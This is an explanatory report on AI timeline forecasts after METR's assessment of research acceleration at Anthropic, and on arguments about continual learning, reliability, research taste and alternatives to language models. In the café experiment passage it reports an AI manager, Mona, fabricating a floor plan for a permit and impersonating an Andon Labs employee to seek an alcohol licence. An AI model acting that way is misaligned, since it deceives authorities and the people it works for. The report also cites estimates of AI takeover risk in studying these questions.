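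Evidence from early 2026 seemed to support this caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to 75% in July. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. According to a passage quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, and the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

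In August the group added two methods that didn't rely on time horizons. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters subtract 1 and extrapolate the excess. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. After three doublings the excess is 4, and they work five times as fast. The new methods barely changed the group's dates, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes its members as "somewhat more confident". Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was around 2030, a little later than Kokotajlo's.

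METR published its report on 5 November. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, its researchers estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up that large. The error matters because lower expectations of this kind of early speed-up had pushed the forecast dates back in December.

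Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and they run out of easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require making employees roughly ten times as productive, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

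The November update includes several new estimates of when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | What the forecasters extend | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about research, in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported gains in productivity, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
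| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A loop in which AI keeps improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The straight line for research taste is the most informative of the simple methods because it assumes no further acceleration. If progress just continues at its recent rate, a SAR arrives in 2027. The two dates depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The labour uplift method gives the latest date. The forecasters say its exponential curve may be too conservative, but employees may also exaggerate how much AI helps them.

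In the method based on ECI points, Lifland and colleagues estimate how much each extra point multiplies research uplift, and extend the growth of that multiplier in a straight line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the multiplier rose from 1.05 to 1.10. Ten points would once have raised uplift by a factor of 1.6 and would now raise it by a factor of 2.6. If the self-reported figures are right, the method gives December 2027. If AI was hardly automating anything a year ago, the forecast is earlier, in July, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within 12 months, which makes the line steeper.

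Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps speeding up the search for still better software without many additional chips. Whether this can happen is one of the central disputes about AI research.

For the filtered model, the group ran its existing simulation with the same parameter ranges and kept the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of these runs have a SAR by February 2027, three months after the update came out, partly because AI in the middle run already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The runs also include the extra speed from further automation. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than was typical in the first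 set of runs.

The February date deserves little weight. The model gave less than a 4% chance to what actually happened. That may have been bad luck, but the model may also have the wrong structure, in which case the surviving runs have the same flaw. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and wrong modelling choices as explanations for the miss, but they reached no strong conclusion and call the analysis highly preliminary. They also published in a hurry and warn of possible errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main result. Accordingly, their overall judgement is less specific than the model's output: they think a SAR will probably arrive sometime in 2027.

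### Christiano's warning and two partial dissents

Christiano's view attracted attention partly because he heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead safety work at the US government's AI institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking only for himself, he said in his interview with Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He means systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

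He put the risk of an AI takeover during the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He calls the risk over three years high. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover roughly as likely as not. He adds that any such number is subjective, because nobody has a quantitative model of a takeover or a set of comparable past events.

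Christiano said in Toronto that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. According to BetaKit, he also expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. That would make later progress faster and harder for outsiders to measure.

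Zvi thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He finds it odd that a few points on a graph changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own pace for months. Past measurements are noisy, and with exponential growth a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. In *AI #195*, he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but also that they might not.

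The AI researcher Ege Erdil is further from the group's position. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Even so, they agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and Erdil doesn't dismiss the possibility of an intelligence explosion within about two years.

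Several prominent people reached the same conclusion within two weeks, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be because they are closely connected. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's post, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. More importantly, they were all responding to the same METR report. According to Mother Jones, the consensus even within this community is that the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

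### Where the argument is weakest

METR's main public comparison is between two 12-month periods. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as it had in the year before. A year is a short time to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. In Epoch AI's analysis, two separate straight lines best fitted the three accelerating measures, which means that progress jumped to a higher speed and then stayed at that speed. Research that speeds itself up should eventually produce a line that keeps getting steeper.

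The growth of reinforcement learning could also plausibly explain a burst. It once took a tiny share of the computing power used in training, so companies could multiply the amount many times over at little cost. Once that share is large, they can keep up the growth only by expanding their supply of chips just as fast, and progress may fall back to its earlier pace. Cotra grants that the acceleration may have started for a mix of reasons, but she points out that METR thinks AI automation is probably most of the reason progress is still this fast.

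This objection weakens the forecast less than it might seem to. The straight-line method's September date puts a SAR about ten months after the November update. If Anthropic's progress fell to half its present speed from then on, the same distance would take 20 months, and the SAR would arrive in July 2028. The forecasts for 2027 would be wrong, but a milestone of this kind would still be "a few years away". A more serious problem is that the line may measure the wrong thing, so that AI could keep improving on that measure without acquiring the judgement a SAR needs.

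The reliance on Anthropic is harder to overcome. METR needs the company's permission to do this work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, including their reasons for crediting AI with the continued acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Mother Jones reported that one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report was missing too much. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

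The uncertainty is large even if one trusts everyone involved. METR's researchers would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If 80% of it is attributed to AI, as before, the AI-driven speed-up is between 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues used the lower figure for May, so someone who believed it would see much less reason to revise a forecast. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in looking fast, because it sold shares to the public that month. In its filing for the sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy, and Cotra thinks it has already met it.

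Other companies describe something similar, and the blogger The Random Archivist collects several of their statements in *2027*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. OpenAI has classified its GPT-6.2 Astra as having High capability for AI self-improvement. These statements make it less likely that Anthropic is mistaken about itself, but none of them includes a figure to compare with METR's.

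The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, which readers easily forget when they repeat a date. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a SAR arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028. The overall chance of a SAR in 2027 is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, so a 2027 arrival goes from likely to unlikely even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

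Many of the people making these forecasts want to bring about such a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants to pause algorithmic progress until security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) are good enough to continue, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* sets out what legislation should contain and which steps Anthropic has taken on its own, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, to help the industry judge its pace.

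A slowdown is still far from certain. Christiano worries that companies can't protect their models and methods well enough, so if a developer finishes a dangerous system and holds it back, someone else may steal and run it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a SAR trained in the near future, and perhaps the weights too. A company that fears this has a reason to keep going even if it would prefer to wait. The forecasts are also harder to score because they assume no serious pause. If there is one and 2027 ends without a SAR, it will be hard to tell whether the pause delayed it or the forecasts were wrong.

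## The case that today's tools are useful but the hard problems remain

Someone can use AI agents every day, accept that they are improving quickly, and still think AGI depends on discoveries nobody has made. On this view, the tools are useful for work that a customer can specify clearly and check easily. A general worker also has to learn the job, avoid ruinous mistakes on long projects, handle situations that come up only once or twice, and choose well when nobody knows the right answer. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Demis Hassabis have all argued along these lines, though each has since changed his mind on at least one point.

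Karpathy's change of view was the narrowest. In October 2025 he expected agents to need another decade before they worked well. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool and their effect on programming to an earthquake. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which is true for coding agents, but the December remarks he quotes are only about programming. Karpathy may still think an agent that can do any job is many years off.

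Patel made his argument in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which should have suited them. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

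In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, but says AI models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 may solve famous mathematical problems, but it can't be his video editor. He no longer thinks people have to fix these weaknesses. He expects AI to become good at AI research while it is still bad at most other things, and then to develop the missing abilities itself.

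Hassabis has the most demanding definition of AGI, which in January included the ability to come up with general relativity. If he still uses that definition, his October forecast implies that researchers will develop everything that is missing within about three years.

Wiblin is less sure. In July 2026 he thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028, but also saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, partly because current methods may be bad at teaching some essential ability. How much time is left depends on which abilities current methods teach badly and how well the workarounds work.

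### Learning on the job

Patel explains the lack of continual learning with a saxophone lesson. A student tries the instrument once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. A company that improves an agent by rewriting its instructions has the same problem.

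An AI needs continual learning to be a general worker, because much of an employee's value comes from months of small corrections. Patel's human editors got better by noticing what his audience liked, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of the job.

The simplest workaround is to keep everything in the context, the text the model reads before producing each word. Models do learn this way. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the result to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from earlier in 2026, presents the optimists' argument that if an employee takes six months to become productive, a long enough context could hold those six months of experience, and the weights would never need to change.

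Longer contexts need more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token to use later. Performance also tends to fall as the context gets longer. Dario Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Training on longer contexts may help, though Patel takes Amodei's remark as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't transfer well to long ones.

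External memory, such as the notes an agent saves for its next session, is cheaper. In 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarized its session about every half hour. Patel found that it often then undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Software is also an easy case for this kind of memory, since most of what matters is already text.

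The most direct approach is to update the weights, but this can erase what the network has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store everything the network has learned, and training on a new example changes whichever weights reduce the error on that example, without protecting the old knowledge.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned that inputs (1, 1) should give 2, using the weights (1, 1). It then has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training doesn't change the second weight and raises the first to 3. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 4. The weights (3, −1) would get both answers right, but training on the new example alone never reaches them. Mixing old examples with the new ones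 would reach them, but this requires storing the old data and repeatedly training on it.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in modern language models. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no counterpart to the hippocampus.

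Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His approach builds on continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that the network can keep learning. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in being right. A demonstration in a model the size of Claude or GPT-6 would be much stronger evidence than his confidence.

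People at Anthropic have been confident too. Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither forecast has visibly come true. Wiblin knew of no progress on the problem by July, and Patel still had no AI editor in late November. A company could have a solution it hasn't released, but Patel expects a half-working version to appear in products first, because companies rush to sell what they have.

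Other replies to Patel's 2025 essay don't depend on a breakthrough. In a comment, Daniel Kokotajlo described companies adding a round of training on recent work every week, and eventually every day. He thought this clumsy method would be good enough until AI researchers found an elegant one, and he gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that ordinary fine-tuning, a short further round of training, could probably already handle Patel's podcasting tasks. He thought most agents failed for other reasons, such as confusion. The success of coding agents since then supports that view.

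If someone solves it, the effects could be very large. A person learns one job at a time, but a developer could merge what thousands of copies of a model learned in different jobs. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and today's models learn almost nothing from that work.

### Staying reliable over long tasks

Reliability is the chance that an agent finishes a job without a mistake that ruins it. Employers need that chance to be high, because an employee who has to check all of the agent's work saves little time. In 2025 some of Patel's guests said AI would have to become a hundred times more reliable before it could do significant jobs.

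Suppose an agent must complete a job of n independent steps, each with probability p of success, and any failure spoils the result. Its chance of finishing the job is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, it finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. The agent has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets it do jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

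But an agent that notices a mistake can often correct it. If it corrects a share c of its errors, its error rate per step falls from e to e × (1 − c). This table starts from an error rate of 1% per step.

| Errors caught and repaired | Remaining errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
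| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing nine out of ten of its errors helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many. Programmers already have tests that reveal many mistakes within seconds, which helps explain why coding agents became useful before other kinds. If an agent negotiating with a supplier misreads an email, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

The calculation also assumes that failures are random. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that any model with a 50% success rate at a given task length shows the same pattern as GPT-5, which always succeeds at a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. If failures were random, three tries and a reliable way to check the results would raise the success rate from 50% to 87.5%. Under METR's rule, extra tries only help with the tasks the model sometimes completes. If it completes those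 half the time, three tries raise its overall success rate to 62.5%, and more tries can't raise it above 67%.

Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that agents cost about 3% of what a person would, so a company could pay for roughly 30 attempts at a task before hiring someone became cheaper. But retrying doesn't help when the model always fails the task or when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

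Results on long office projects are still poor. AA-Briefcase, a test released in mid-2026, gives models about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files and people who want conflicting things. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in about 3% of tasks. A model can score this low and still do much of the work well. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. An employer might be glad of such a draft, but would still need someone to find the roughly three requirements it missed.

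The usual reply is that scale has been reducing errors all along, which is how Wiblin explains why agents took off in late 2025. METR's time horizons have also kept growing, so models now always pass some tasks that they once always failed and later passed only sometimes. This is the best answer to any of the problems in this section because it rests on a long measured trend. But the trend doesn't show that models are improving equally fast at work unlike METR's tasks.

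### Learning from few examples

A general worker has to learn from little data, because many situations come up only a few times. A company enters the Japanese market once, and a lawyer may see a certain kind of dispute three times in a career.

In his essay on learning on the job, Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person during training. AI companies make up for this by giving models enormous amounts of practice. For example, a thousand copies of an agent can try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program. Patel calls tasks that can be practiced this way "grindable", and he thinks being grindable matters as much as whether software can check the result.

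Patel's evidence is the slow progress of agents that use websites and ordinary office software. It's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, yet agents improved much more slowly at this than at coding. They can't practise at scale on the real site, because Amazon would soon block a thousand bots going through the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites for them, but when he wrote this it took a lot of human labour. He expected agents to improve quickly once AI could build the imitations itself. He saw no similar way to practise winning an election or founding a rocket company, where one attempt takes years and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed.

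Optimists point out that a company pays once to train a model and then uses it billions of times. If a model needs a million times as much practice as a person, and the company spreads the cost over a billion sessions, each session bears the cost of a thousandth of one person's practice. This makes training affordable for any skill with a million examples to learn from, but it can't supply examples that don't exist.

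For rarer skills, AI companies rely on what a model picks up within a session. They are betting that practice on millions of varied tasks will make models good at learning new things from context, even if training itself remains wasteful. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He suggests testing it by measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. The final score alone wouldn't answer the question, because a model that needs a thousand attempts could end up with the same score as a person who needs ten minutes.

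Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see where past progress came from. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, mainly because researchers had learned to filter text and generate artificial examples more effectively. Models can therefore improve a lot while the network itself still learns slowly.

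Greenblatt replies that AI doesn't have to learn as efficiently as people do. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, some 3,000 times as many. After such a run, an AI that learned as much from each calculation as a person does would be far beyond any human. He therefore expects AI companies to use tricks and far more data to automate their research before anyone builds an AI that learns that efficiently.

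### Research taste

Workers outside research also need something like research taste, the judgement of what is worth pursuing, when they decide what to do next month. This judgement is hard to train because the result of a choice may take months to appear, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

Today's models partly make up for weak taste with persistence. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of dots can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove it and worked through them until only one was left. The ingredients were already in the literature, but most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried to refute it. One mathematician had started the same type of proof but gave up because it was so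 laborious.

Anthropic has tested research taste more directly. It took past decisions by its own researchers and asked its Mythos model which direction it would have chosen. The model proposed something better 64% of the time when the researchers thought they had gone wrong, and 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. Other AI systems judged the proposals using information about how the work had turned out.

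The 64% is the less useful figure, because nobody knows in advance which decisions will turn out badly. If one decision in five were a mistake, the model would improve on 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%, or about 29% of all decisions. A research team would benefit only if it could tell which suggestions to accept, which also takes taste. Still, a model that can improve on a fifth of the decisions experts are happy with is close to being useful.

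METR's November assessment supports the same conclusion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarised it as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

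Mathematicians have noticed the same gap in their own field. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, written by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. It argues that current AI could have helped people develop compressed sensing faster, but wouldn't have come up with the question of whether so few scans could be enough.

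Patel accepts this and argues that AI research needs less of this kind of taste than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand something, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and trying thousands of modest ideas is often a good way to find out. He reports Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before its 2017 publication, because researchers already had its main component. An AI that knew all the literature and never got bored might have invented it sooner.

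The transformer is a favorable example because we know in hindsight which ideas to combine. In 2015, a tireless AI system would also have had thousands of other combinations to try, with limited chips to test them on. Whether persistence can replace research judgment depends on how much computing power it takes to rule out the bad ideas.

### Work without an automatic check

Most jobs involve tasks such as setting a strategy or deciding which complaint deserves attention. A program can't check whether these were done well, as it can with a proof or code. Wiblin calls AI's weakness at such "messy" tasks the strongest argument against AGI arriving soon.

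When developers can't check an AI's work directly, they have partial substitutes. They can ask people to compare answers, have another AI grade the work, build a simulation, or hope that practice on checkable tasks carries over to the others. Wiblin reviewed the results of several tests in July 2026, before GPT-6 and the latest Claude models came out.

| Test | What the AI does | Result | Main weakness |
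|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined assignments from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time | AI graders; tasks, not whole jobs |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human player might make over $60,000 | The best strategy is odd and ruthless |
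| Café in Stockholm | Manages staff, orders and permits | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | One café; most new ones fail anyway |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manages stock, staff and strategy | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months | One shop, in a city with very high rents |

Models have made a lot of progress on tasks that someone else has defined, such as those in GDPval. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best models beat the human experts about 40% of the time. The shops test models on work that nobody has defined for them. Andon Labs, which runs both experiments, put an AI called Mona in charge of the café. Mona dealt with Swedish bureaucracy to arrange electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and sold more than $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an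 Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs even though the café can't cook them.

The AI in charge of the San Francisco shop ran it passably from day to day but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Wiblin sums up the trend as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He adds that the tests of messy and clean work differ too much to show whether AI is catching up on the messy kind or falling further behind.

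Writing is another example. In late November, Zvi still considered AI "remarkably bad" at it, in the same issue of his newsletter that reported the Riemann proof. Readers can tell good prose from bad, but no program can test an essay the way it can test code. Machine checking matters even in mathematics. According to CNA, mistakes have already led OpenAI to withdraw some of the 722 papers it released in October.

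Those who think scale will be enough expect training on checkable work to make models much better at other tasks too. An agent that has practised planning, noticing errors and recovering from them in thousands of coding projects may also do better at running a café. Wiblin says outsiders still know very little about the size of this effect, though the companies may have measured it. If it is small, the next models could be superhuman at programming but still mediocre at running a café.

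### Whether AI could solve the problems itself

If AI developed its missing abilities itself, as Patel now expects, it would overcome all these weaknesses at once. An AI that can't run a café might still do excellent AI research, provided a machine can check it. Patel imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

One of his readers, Cindy Wu, objected that he had skipped the difficult part. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define a score that reflects what they want and that a model can't game. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas into such measures.

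Patel answers that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is what pretraining improves. Another is whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity, which is close to the standard Hassabis set in January. Patel also argues that improvements usually spread beyond the area where people first measure them. Researchers built the transformer for translation and debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and both proved useful far more widely.

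These examples are good evidence that new methods spread, but they don't fully answer Wu. Text prediction improved enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-6, yet Patel still can't hire GPT-6 as an editor, so even an accurate measure can leave out the ability in question. The evidence that AI is speeding up research has a similar limit. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled applies to tasks that people can easily measure.

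Patel's plan could also be circular. Human researchers develop taste over years of running experiments and seeing which ones fail. If AI has to acquire taste the same way, it needs continual learning before it can do the research that is supposed to produce continual learning. The plan works only if AI can get taste from another source, such as records of past experiments, or can test so many ideas that it hardly needs taste.

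## The case that language models are the wrong road

Patel and Wiblin think language models lack abilities that more work, or the models themselves, may eventually supply. Some well-known researchers say language models are the wrong starting point, and that no amount of engineering on them will yield AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks an intelligent system has to predict the effects of its actions. Rich Sutton wants it to learn from its own experience instead of copying people. Gary Marcus thinks it needs explicit symbols. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that the field has mistaken skill for intelligence.

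Sutton and Marcus both doubt language models, but they disagree about what to build instead. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that rely on computing power keep beating systems that have researchers' own knowledge built in, while Marcus wants researchers to build in more structure.

In early 2025 many academics shared the doubt. In a survey included in AAAI (2025), a report from one of the field's main scientific societies, 76% of those who answered the question said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

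The question was also about more than language models, since "current approaches" covers every method in use. But "scaling up" leaves out new ideas, so a researcher who expected AGI to come from a language model plus one good invention could have answered "unlikely". The respondents, who were mostly academics, also answered before the coding agents of late 2025 and all the results of 2026.

### LeCun and predicting consequences

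LeCun argues that text leaves out things children learn by seeing. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second to the brain. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned that an unsupported cup falls and that a pushed chair slides, which few people write down.

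The obvious fix is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next token. LeCun thinks this fails because most of a frame is unpredictable. Nobody can say where each leaf on a tree will be in a second's time, and a network that has to guess every pixel either blurs the possibilities together or wastes its capacity on leaves. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he set out in a 2022 paper, makes its predictions about a summary of the scene:

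1. An encoder, E, turns what the camera shows now, x, into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. A second encoder, E′, does the same for what the camera shows later, y.
3. A predictor, P, takes E(x) and an action, a, and guesses the second list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to shrink the gap between the guess and the real summary, ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖.

The encoder can omit the leaves because training doesn't require it to represent them. But it could also give every scene the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. One way to prevent this is to make E′ a slowly updated average of E instead of training it directly.

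To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one that should end closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, looks again, and repeats the process. A language model can describe a plan, but it works by choosing the next token, and LeCun thinks planning needs this separate search through predicted consequences.

The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Meta trained it first on more than a million hours of video, with no record of actions, and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The system controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and it picked up objects and put them where they belonged in 65–80% of attempts. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, and for longer tasks the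 researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate stages. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop such systems at his own company, AMI Labs.

Learning to move unfamiliar objects from 62 hours of robot data is impressive, and language models lack that kind of data efficiency. But it is a small achievement compared with what language models did in the following year. No JEPA system had become a serious rival at programming, mathematics or office work by late 2026, so the case for LeCun's approach still rests mainly on his objections to language models.

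One of those objections has weakened. LeCun has argued that a model that writes one token at a time must drift off course as its errors accumulate, but this argument doesn't apply to models that notice and correct their mistakes. His claim that text leaves out what a model needs to understand the physical world has held up better, and a robot could test it. If a model that had learned mostly from text could tidy kitchens it had never seen, with no more practice than a video-trained rival, LeCun would be wrong. Success by a model first trained on a million hours of video wouldn't refute him, because that is the kind of training he recommends.

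### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton's complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, and never finds out what happens next. In a September 2025 conversation with Patel he said that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts. Sutton helped develop a rule that does this with numbers. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation, and corrects that estimate after every step:

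V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, and r is the reward received on the way. The number γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose the agent expected a total reward of 10, received 2, and now expects another 5. With γ at 1, the new total is 7, which is 3 less than it expected. If α is 0.1, the agent lowers its old estimate by a tenth of that difference, from 10 to 9.7, without anyone having to show it the right move.

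AI companies already do something like this when they train models by trial and reward on proofs and code. Sutton would answer that this learning stops when training ends, and that it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal by imitation. Patel suggested to him that imitation could be a useful starting point. Sutton replied, in effect, that a system without a goal has no standard for judging whether any of its knowledge is true.

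Games provide evidence for both men. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human Go players, and its successor AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, became stronger. But Bouchard (2025) notes in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that DeepMind's AlphaStar could not learn StarCraft II from scratch and had to imitate human players first. It then needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. Even if a human professional had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, AlphaStar would have practiced over 2,500 times as much.

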